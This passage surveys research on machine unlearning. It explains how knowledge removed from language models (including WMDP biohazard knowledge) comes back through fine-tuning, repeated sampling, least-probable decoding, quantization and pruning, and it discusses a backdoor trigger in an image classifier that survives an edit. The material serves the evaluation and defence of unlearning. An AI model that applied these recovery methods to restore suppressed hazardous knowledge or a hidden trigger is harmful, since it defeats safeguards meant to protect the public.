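Hu and colleagues had trained on text about the same subject as the questions. They made sure the text contained no direct answers, but a sceptic could still argue that the model had learned new information from it instead of recovering what it knew before.

Feng and colleagues show that the worry is serious with an experiment on Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about them. The team fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on other questions about them rose significantly. The model must have picked up regularities in how the questions and answers were written. An unlearned model could improve in the same way and appear to remember information it no longer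 has.

They extend the objection to adversarial prefixes. A prefix of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits:

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$$

Giving the right answers to 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix is large enough to contain them. But the search that produced the RMU prefix used only a handful of questions and had no access to the answers to the rest.

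In the main case, fine-tuning is even less likely to have taught the model the answers, because arithmetic problems contain no virology. An earlier result also makes that explanation hard to believe. As Feng and colleagues recount, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU-treated Zephyr on just five samples from the retain set. Its biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, closing 94% of the gap to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples cannot have taught the answers to more than a thousand questions. Such training could teach a model how to take the test, however, and the GradDiff result is a reason to check for that.

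In one case, recovery needed no training. Fan and colleagues took an NPO model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. Compression adds no information about the books, yet the model's score on questions about them rose from 2.1 to 30.3. But the same compression lowered the score of an RMU model and left NPO's accuracy on WMDP unchanged.

The most careful answer to the objection comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They begin by defining removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's parameters should look no different from how they would have looked had the answer been the other year. In mathematical terms,

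$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ stands for the parameters after the original training, $U(\theta)$ for the parameters after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test is indirect. Unlearning is applied to a set of facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. The model is then fine-tuned on four fifths of the facts and tested on the remaining fifth. Because the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, if the model gets the held-out answers right, it must still have had them.

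Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others. The models had been unlearned with RMU, GradDiff or training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger divided each unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the ratio was at least 88% for every method that left its other abilities mostly intact.

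This ratio is higher than the gap recovered because it counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 75%, for instance, a ratio of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%. That is 82% of the way from guessing to the original's score, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

They also checked that the facts were independent. For one dataset, they invented names and birth years at random and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Feng and colleagues' result with Phi-1.5 shows why this check is necessary. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) applied a similar check to image classifiers. Many unlearned models regained accuracy on the forget set after fine-tuning, but the retrained reference stayed at 50%.

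The study's main exception also involved the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After they unlearned the birthdays with GradDiff or wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%, although recovery after RMU was still high. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model facts about invented people and then unlearn those facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for ordinary knowledge.

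A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then not expose the others. The test also needs facts that nobody could infer from one another, so it does not suit skills such as programming.

Hu and colleagues used the same idea with names and titles. They trained Phi-1.5 on facts about TOFU authors, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on questions that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. Asked to complete a list of one novelist's best-known works, the model answered "Tensor Law" before retraining, but afterward it again correctly named the omitted book, "Le Petit Sultan". They also took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and retrained it on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the house-elves, it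 answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded when the unlearning was light, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

### Why loosely related text can be enough

Hu and colleagues suspected that unlearning leaves associations between words in place. They trained a model to memorise long lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists only up to the word "Anthony". "Mark" also became more likely, although it never followed "Anthony" in the retraining text. When the original lists contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of tests after 17 retraining steps, compared with 23% for three repetitions and zero for one.

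Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the sentence structure of a retraining text affects how well it restores forgotten information more than its topic does. In an earlier benchmark, texts closer to the forgotten topic had restored more, but the texts differed in length, so some models had received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

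The researchers then tested the effects of topic and sentence structure separately. The model had to forget the full names of some TOFU authors, which it had learned from questions such as which author was born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained questions in the same style that asked for the full names of different people. After 50 steps of reversed training on the forget set, retraining on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while retraining on the second recovered them within a few steps.

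This is also strong evidence that the fine-tuning did not teach the models the forgotten information. The first set contained the forgotten authors' names, in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", and did not help. The second set worked even though it never mentioned those authors.

To explain this, the team divided each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is ...") and its keywords, the name itself. They compared how strongly unlearning had suppressed each part:

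$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The two losses measure how improbable the template and the keywords are under the model. The ratio of template loss to keyword loss rose steadily during unlearning, so the training was suppressing the template more than the name. Any text with the same phrasing could then restore the template, and the name came back with it. When the team paraphrased the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer came back.

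Fine-tuning on arithmetic recovered 92% of the gap for RMU, perhaps because a small disturbance to the few layers RMU changed is enough to stop the noise. Shared phrasing probably doesn't explain the recovery, since word problems don't look much like multiple-choice biology questions and RMU doesn't suppress particular phrases in the answer.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer a more general account, in which some neurons learn to suppress an answer that other neurons still supply. They estimate the influence of each neuron on an answer by

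$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The second factor is how fast that probability changes with the activation. A positive $A_i$ means that the neuron pushes towards the answer, and a negative one that it pushes against it.

Real removal should shrink the positive influences. When the team compared models before and after unlearning, the negative influences had usually grown by more than the positive ones had shrunk. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". If later training disturbs these neurons, the model can give the answer again.

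The researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Llama that had unlearned facts about celebrities, retrained it on a tenth of those facts, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0% to 68% when the model had unlearned the facts through plain reversed training, 53% with RMU, 48% with GradDiff and 18% with NPO. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%. This second result is weaker evidence of recovery because the team treated 33% as chance level, so a model that had merely started guessing differently could have reached similar scores.

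A gradient only estimates the effect of small changes, so the influence scores alone do not prove that these neurons hide anything. The team's fix for GradDiff provides better evidence. It penalizes any growth in negative influence, so training has to lower the positive influences instead. After the same retraining on a tenth of the facts, accuracy on the rest was only 15% with the penalty, compared with 48% without it.

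## Asking an unlearned model the same question 64 times

Fine-tuning and ablation change the unlearned model before testing, but a tester can also leave it unchanged and ask the same question repeatedly. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so a rare answer may appear on the fiftieth attempt. In most unlearning benchmarks, the model answers each question only once, with a setting under which rare answers never appear.

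### Greedy decoding and sampling

To choose the next token, the software first turns the model's scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A low temperature favours the leading tokens. Another setting, top-p, cuts off the tail: at 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

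Suppose that after unlearning, an answer begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time and with the first token of the forgotten fact 2% of the time. Greedy decoding will never show the fact, but sampling will produce that first token about once in fifty attempts. Unlearning can easily leave this small probability because training only has to make the right answer less likely than some other answer to pass a greedy test, and the NPO loss has less effect as the forgotten text becomes unlikely.

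Once an unlearned model produces the first token of a protected answer, it often produces the rest. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked an unlearned model 500 times for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. The "4" had an average probability of about 18% after the pound sign, and the final zero had 86% after "£45.5". These averages come from only two leaking answers, but the pattern is what one would expect if unlearning had mainly suppressed the start of the answer.

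### The bus to Hel

MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, includes a question about which number will replace 666 on the bus to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, three unlearned models gave replies that would have passed a surface test. The GradDiff model produced a BBC disclaimer about external sites, the NPO model a fragment about debris, and the BLUR-NPO model praise of God. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that gives one of the two training goals priority over the other.

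Reisizadeh and colleagues then drew 64 answers from each of the three models and selected the one from each that leaked most. All three selected answers contained "669". The temperature was only 0.2, which raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power, so a token half as likely as the top token at temperature 1 becomes only 1/32 as likely. The right tokens were therefore probably not much less likely than the top ones at temperature 1.

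But the retrained reference, which had never seen the article, also produced 669 in its worst sample. It may simply have guessed, since the question mentions 666. If a model changes only the last digit and picks evenly among the nine alternatives, its chance of hitting 669 at least once in 64 attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{64} \approx 99.9\%$$

A sampled answer is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if the unlearned model gives it more often than the retrained one does. Names are usually better evidence than bus numbers. When asked to name an invented author born in Tel Aviv, the retrained model answered "Amos Golan" even in the worst of 128 samples, whereas the NPO model gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model can also be right for reasons other than luck. It gave the correct number of jobs Vodafone planned to cut, 11,000, which is hard to guess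 but may have appeared in the articles that remained in its training data.

### Leak@k

To measure how leakage grows with repeated asking, the team defined leak@k as the expected highest leakage score among $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Each score $S_j$ runs from 0, for no leak, to 1, for a complete one. One could estimate this by drawing 64 answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one batch to the next. The team instead draws $n = 200$ answers per question and averages the highest score over every possible group of $k$ of them. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(n)}$, this average is

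$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} s_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that the answer ranked $j$ is the highest-ranked one in a random group of $k$.

If the score is a plain yes or no, the estimate is simply the chance that such a group contains at least one leak. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, leak@1 is 4/200, or 2%, and

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}64} = 1-\frac{\binom{196}{64}}{\binom{200}{64}} = 1-\frac{136\cdot135\cdot134\cdot133}{200\cdot199\cdot198\cdot197}\approx 79\%$$

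An average over samples would hide most of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, an NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These rates are close because two shifts nearly cancelled out. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%.

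Leak@k overstates what an attacker learns, because replies are scored against the correct answer. An attacker who doesn't know the answer has to work out which of the 64 replies to believe. That is easy for a password, since the attacker can try each one, but much harder for a date of birth, unless the correct date comes up more often than the others.

A clean result also has limits. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had earlier sampled from a Llama model that had unlearned Harry Potter and looked clean under greedy decoding. They calculated the highest leak rate compatible with the samples, and for 38% of the questions it was above 10%. When none of $n$ samples leaks, their bound becomes

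$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. At $\alpha = 1\%$, even 1,024 clean answers are compatible with a leak rate of 0.45%, and at that rate a reader who asks 64 times has a 25% chance of seeing a leak.

Asking the same question 64 times tests only one wording of it. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt drew out the secret under greedy decoding. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

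### What counts as a leak

The result also depends on how one scores an answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared four rules for written answers:

- Word overlap (ROUGE-L) measures how much of the wording the answer shares with the correct one.
- Embedding similarity turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them.
- Entailment uses a small language model to judge whether the correct answer follows from the given one.
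- A model as judge gets the question and both answers and decides whether the protected information came through.

The scoring rules give different results for a TOFU question about the genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in Historical Fiction", and the model replied that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". The reply scored 0.8 on word overlap and 0.826 on embedding similarity, because nearly everything matches except the genre. Entailment and the judge both correctly gave it 0.

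The team used entailment and a judge for TOFU, where the answers are full sentences. For MUSE-News they used word overlap, which works better there because an answer such as "669" contains only the protected information. For WMDP they counted correct letters, as is usual, and added a judge after an RMU model chose a wrong option but gave part of the right answer in its explanation.

Taking the highest of 64 scores also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, it will flag at least one of 64 harmless answers about 47% of the time. This is another reason to run the same test on the retrained reference.

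### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The table gives leak@k by entailment on TOFU, with temperature and top-p both at 1. NPO+ENT is the remedy proposed by Scholten and colleagues, which trains the model to vary its answers less. The last column subtracts the retrained model's score:

$$\text{excess kept} = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}$$

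where each $L$ is a model's leak@64.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@64 | Excess kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.844 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.786 | 79% |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.712 | 53% |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.692 | 46% |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.565 | 0% |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.496 | below retrained |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.029 | below retrained |

BLUR-NPO has a lower leakage score than the retrained model, which never saw the material. Without that comparison, its score could be misread as showing that it still leaks half of what it should have forgotten. GradDiff and NPO do retain knowledge by this measure, though much less than their raw scores suggest.

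Leakage on TOFU depended more on top-p than on temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat however many times the team repeated a question, even at temperature 1. This is probably because the most likely token often has more than 20% of the probability by itself, which makes sampling the same as greedy decoding. A company can control top-p for its customers, but not for people who have downloaded the model.

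On MUSE-News, leak@64 was 0.94 for the original model, 0.90 for NPO and 0.74 for BLUR-NPO. Some of this leakage must be luck, as the bus question shows.

On WMDP biology, an RMU model leaked almost nothing when sampled at low randomness and clearly more at high randomness. An NPO model stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, however often the team asked. Its written answers were gibberish, and the judge found no leaks in them. The team calls this over-forgetting. Sampling is a weak test of such a model, since another NPO model that wrote gibberish regained much of its WMDP score after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

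### RULE, and answers that are too well hidden

The team's own method, RULE, uses repeated sampling during training. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning, samples 20 answers to every forget-set question, adds any that leak to the forget set, and trains the model again. It repeats this cycle three times. The process took about two hours on TOFU. Leak@64 fell to 0.029, and the model did slightly better on retain-set questions than the original, at 0.397 against 0.369.

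On MUSE-News, RULE lowered leak@64 only to 0.64, and the retain score dropped from the original's 0.32 to 0.20. One possible reason for the difference from TOFU is that the TOFU test uses the same questions RULE trains on, while the MUSE training and test questions did not overlap.

The TOFU score is also suspiciously good. A model never trained on these authors would guess some answers correctly, as the retrained model quite often did. An unlearned model that almost never gives the right answer has probably learned to avoid it, which requires some information about the answer.

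Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, exploited this kind of avoidance. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model invented personal details of 400 people, then made it unlearn the postcodes of five of them. Asked for Taylor Zimmerman's postcode, a model unlearned by reversed training wrote a string of sevens, sixes and eights. The team then supplied the opening of the answer and restricted each position to letters or digits, as the Canadian format requires. At each position they took the *least* probable character:

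$$v_t = \arg\min_{v\in\tilde{\mathcal V}_t} \Pr(v\mid q, v_{<t})$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal V}_t$ is the set of characters allowed at position $t$, $q$ is the question with the opening of the answer, and $v_{<t}$ are the characters already chosen. This gave the correct postcode, N5J2E7. Across the forgotten postcodes, the method scored about 97% on a measure that counts matching characters. It gained nothing with the retrained reference. Five postcodes are a small sample, and the method needs the probabilities of all the tokens, but a random guess would match far fewer characters.

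One model had been trained to reply "I don't know". When the team allowed it only digits that fit a birth year and took the most probable ones, as is usual, the error score fell from 0.82 to 0.03. RULE also trains against right answers, so it would be worth checking both its most and least probable answers.

In a later paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, some of the *Leak@k* team (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained small decoders to write answers directly from a model's intermediate activations. When asked about an event in 2005, an NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 wrote 2005. Their method, PARS, trains against such decoders, and they report that it reduced leak@64 on TOFU by 82.7%.

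### Rounding the unlearning away

People often compress a model before using it, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by storing each parameter, or weight, with fewer bits. In the simplest version, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

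$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 9. At 4 bits both values round to 0 and the change disappears, while at 8 bits they stay apart. Unlearning mostly makes small changes, because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. Rounding can therefore turn the unlearned model back into something close to a compressed copy of the original.

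Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after compression on the news and Harry Potter parts of MUSE. Models unlearned with methods that try to protect other abilities kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. One NPO model scored 0.4 out of 100 on reproducing the Harry Potter text, and 66.0 after compression to 4 bits. A reference model retrained without that text scored 13.6 when compressed, so luck explains little of the recovery.

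Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, can have the same effect. In tests on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a GradDiff model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.028, compared with 0.104 for the retrained reference and 0.992 for the original. Quantization to 4 bits raised this to 0.672, and pruning a fifth of the weights raised it to 0.979. In one type of layer, 76% of the weights that unlearning had changed most were among the smallest tenth, which pruning removes first. SimNPO, an NPO variant, had changed the weights two to four times as much as GradDiff. Its average probability for the right answers rose to only 0.210 after quantization, but to 0.935 after pruning 30% of the weights.

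Quantizing an unlearned model doesn't always bring information back. Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered almost none of their invented birth years and insurance numbers by quantization alone. They had unlearned with a learning rate of 0.0002, twenty times the peak rate in the MUSE benchmark, so the changes to the weights were probably large enough to survive the rounding.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy works in a similar way, with a high learning rate applied only to the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten text. With this remedy, the NPO model's score for reproducing Harry Potter stayed at 0 after compression, but its score on related material it was meant to retain fell from 57.0 to 46.1 even before compression. Newer methods have done better on some measures. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin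 Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised word-for-word recall of the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, although the score on questions about their content rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

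## An image classifier whose hidden trigger passed the output tests

A model's output can be clean while an earlier layer still holds the information, so a tester who samples only the output can miss it no matter how many samples they draw. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible and demonstrates it in an image classifier. Judged by its output, the classifier had almost entirely lost a hidden trigger, but the trigger came back within ten training steps.

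### The trigger and the edit

To plant a trigger, an attacker puts a mark on some of the training pictures and labels them all as one class. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but assigns any picture with the mark to the attacker's class. A defender wants to remove the link between the mark and the class.

The team trained ResNet-18, an image network, on 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as cats and ships. They poisoned 450 of the pictures, using a different mark in each of three experiments: a small white square (BadNets), a faint noise pattern over the whole picture (Blended), and a slight warping (WaNet). They then imagined a defender who had found only 45 of the 450 poisoned pictures.

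The defender edits one layer, without any training, by deleting the directions in which the activations of the 45 known pictures differ most from those of clean pictures, relative to how much clean pictures vary. The team tried this at a middle layer and at the last layer before the read-out, the final step that turns activations into ten class scores. Based on a validation test, they chose the middle layer for BadNets and WaNet and the later layer for Blended.

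The table gives the share of marked test pictures that the network put in the attacker's class. SalUn, used here in simplified form, is an existing unlearning method that retrains the weights that matter most for the known poisoned pictures.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Retrained without the 45 known pictures | 94.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% |
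| One-layer edit | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| SalUn | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Retrained without all 450 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The edit lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.2 points, so it had worked by the usual tests. The team then trained the edited networks a little further, using 120 clean pictures and 8 of the 45 known poisoned ones in each step. They gave clean networks the same training, because these pictures could also teach the trigger to a network that had never had it.

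| Network | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, edited | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| BadNets, clean | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Blended, edited | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended, clean | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| WaNet, edited | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| WaNet, clean | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

For Blended, only the first step is informative, because after that a clean network learns the pattern almost as fast. For BadNets, the fifth step is the most informative. As a further check, the team tried to teach the edited BadNets network a new trigger, a red patch in another corner. After five steps, the red patch worked on 6% of pictures, while the old white square worked on 98% again. The WaNet result is weaker because the clean network had half-learned the trigger after ten steps.

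The paper's most striking figures come from applying the last-layer edit to all three triggers, which worked again on 97%, 100% and 76% of pictures after a single step. For BadNets, that edit had left the trigger working on 39% of pictures, so it hardly passed the output test. The team also wrongly predicted that clean networks would still be below 10% after ten steps with BadNets and WaNet, and it chose to emphasize the first step after seeing the results. The basic finding still held up well. With the last-layer edit, the trigger came back after one step in nine of ten further settings, which varied the pictures, the number of poisoned pictures and the network.

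### Retraining from an incomplete list

Retraining without the 45 known pictures left the trigger intact because the new network learned it from the other 405. In one sense the new network was still a correct reference, since those 45 pictures had no influence on it.

An unlearning method that matched this reference perfectly would therefore leave the trigger working on 76% to 100% of marked pictures. The one-layer edit, which nearly stopped the trigger from affecting the output, would count as a failure because it differs so much from the reference. The reference would be the right target if the 45 pictures belonged to someone who had asked for their deletion, but it is a poor one for removing a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, unless the forget set contains every example the model learned it from.

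The team also tried to find the remaining poisoned pictures. They ranked all the remaining pictures by how strongly their activations pointed in the directions found from the 45 known ones, then threw out the highest-ranked and retrained. With a strict cut-off, this caught 89% of the hidden Blended pictures, but roughly 45 poisoned pictures were left among some 44,600, and the trigger still worked 89% of the time. A looser cut-off caught all of them and lowered the rate to 0.2%, but also threw out hundreds of clean pictures. For WaNet, throwing out the same number of pictures caught only 68% of the hidden ones, and the trigger still worked 17% of the time, which was worse than the edit. Throwing out about three times as many caught 90% and lowered the rate to 3%.

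### Why no output score can settle it

The proof that outputs cannot establish removal takes only a few lines. Let $f$ be the original model and $h_f(x)$ its activations for input $x$ at the last hidden layer. Let $g$ be any model that passes the output tests, for instance one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Its scores are $g(x) = V_g h_g(x) + b_g$, where $V_g$ and $b_g$ are the weights and constants of its read-out. Now build a third model whose last hidden layer holds both sets of activations side by side, with zero weights on the old ones:

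$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{bmatrix}V_g & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix}+b_g=V_g h_g(x)+b_g=g(x)$$

The combined model's hidden layer contains everything the original model's did, but its output matches the retrained model's for every possible input. Any score that depends only on outputs must therefore be the same for the combined and retrained models, including accuracy on the forget set, the success of an attacker who can only query the model, and the distance from the retrained model's outputs. The same reasoning applies to leak@k, since two language models with identical outputs leak equally often in 64 samples or in a million.

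*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) had earlier proved that two classifiers can agree on every output and differ in their hidden activations, using a construction that needs no extra width. ResNet-18 turns 512 activations into ten scores, so the activations can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score, and those directions can hold information. This partly answers the objection that nobody would release a model joined to its predecessor and that an inspector would notice the oversized layer.

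A simpler example is to make a classifier forget cats by deleting its output for "cat". Accuracy on cats falls to zero, accuracy on the other classes cannot fall, and the hidden layers don't change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included this method among 14 for making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3. Nearly all of them, including this one, reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, so the output test could not distinguish between them.

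The proof shows only that such models can exist, not how often real unlearning methods produce them. It also applies to a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and what the model learns in the next few steps depends on its hidden layers, which is why a few training steps could expose a trigger that the output had hidden.

### Present but unused

Nothing in the combined model uses the old activations. As long as nobody changes the model, it doesn't have the information in any sense that matters to a customer who only sees its answers.

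The zero weights give much less protection against someone who can train the model. With the usual training loss $L$, the gradient for the read-out weights $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=(p-y)\,h^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted class probabilities, $y$ marks the correct class and $h$ is the list of activations. A weight of zero on an active feature therefore moves at the very first step. A model without the feature would have to build it first. The last-layer edit is close to this situation in practice, because it changes the read-out so that it ignores certain directions and leaves the activations themselves alone. This probably explains why one step was enough to bring Blended back.

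Unused information can also return without anybody trying to recover it. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), an experimenter erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small language model and then erased two unrelated concepts. After the later erasures, the fact's negative log-probability, which is higher when the model assigns the fact a lower probability, fell from 8.91 to 4.85. It had been 0.05 before any erasure, so the return was partial.

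It seems reasonable to count unused information as retained when the assumed reader can open or train the model, or when the developer will keep modifying it. But the model has to contain more of that information than a model that never had the protected material, because networks carry a lot of information they were never trained to carry. At an early layer of a clean network, a small classifier could perfectly distinguish pictures with the Blended pattern from plain ones, although the network had never been trained on the pattern. The early layers pass on the pattern from the picture itself.

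### How to train and read a probe

That small classifier was a probe. To train one, a tester freezes the model, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activations $h_i$ at one layer. The label $z_i$ might be 1 for a marked picture and 0 for a plain one. The tester then fits a simple rule, usually a linear one,

$$\hat z_i = w^{\top}h_i + b$$

by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the predictions $\hat z_i$ closest to the labels. Inputs that the probe did not train on supply the score, which is either accuracy or

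$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average label. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always answering with the average.

A high probe score means that a simple rule can predict the label from that layer's activations, but the model may not use that information. A low score means only that this kind of probe failed. Probes on RMU's noisy activations scored close to chance, for example, even though most of the knowledge was recoverable.

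The more useful test in the trigger experiment was to fit a new read-out. The team froze each network and refitted its final step on the last hidden activations for all 45,000 training pictures, including the 450 poisoned ones.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 99.9% | 73.2% |
| One-layer edit | 3.3% | 42.1% | 15.7% |
| SalUn | 95.0% | 99.9% | 79.4% |
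| Clean | 1.5% | 57.5% | 2.4% |

SalUn had the best results on the output tests, but the trigger was still fully intact inside the network. Further training would not always have revealed this. After ten steps of it, the WaNet trigger worked on 38% of pictures in the SalUn network and 49% in the clean one, so a tester who relied on relearning speed would have passed the SalUn network.

The edit looks much better here, but the table covers only the activations after the edit. For BadNets, a read-out fitted to the activations just before the edited point gave 81%, compared with 4% for a clean network. For Blended, it gave 100%. A tester has to probe every layer, so the team reports results for all of them.

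### Older warnings about probes

Researchers who tried to remove gender or race from language representations ran into the same problems years ago. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network on tweets, for example to predict whether the author had used a happy or a sad emoji. A second network, the adversary, tried to guess the author's race from the first one's activations. The first network trained to do its own task well and to make the adversary fail, by lowering

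$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. The adversary ended at 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and the removal looked complete. But a fresh classifier of exactly the same design, trained afterwards on the same tweets, got 56.0%. On new tweets it got 59.7%.

The method had removed some of the information, since a classifier could recover the attribute with 64.5% accuracy from a network trained without an adversary. Across the four tested combinations of task and attribute, between 41% and 84% of the accuracy above guessing survived. The adversary probably failed because the first network had learned to defeat that particular adversary as it was at each point in training. A probe used to remove information therefore cannot also be used to test whether the information is gone.

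A test can also mislead when a method removes exactly what the test measures. Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed along the direction from "she" to "he". Two popular methods removed bias by this measure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) took the 5,000 words that had been most biased, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the original bias of the rest. The classifier was right for 88.9% of the words after one method and 96.5% after the other, compared with about 98% before any treatment. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which revealed its original bias. The accuracy would be lower for an average word, because these were the most biased ones.

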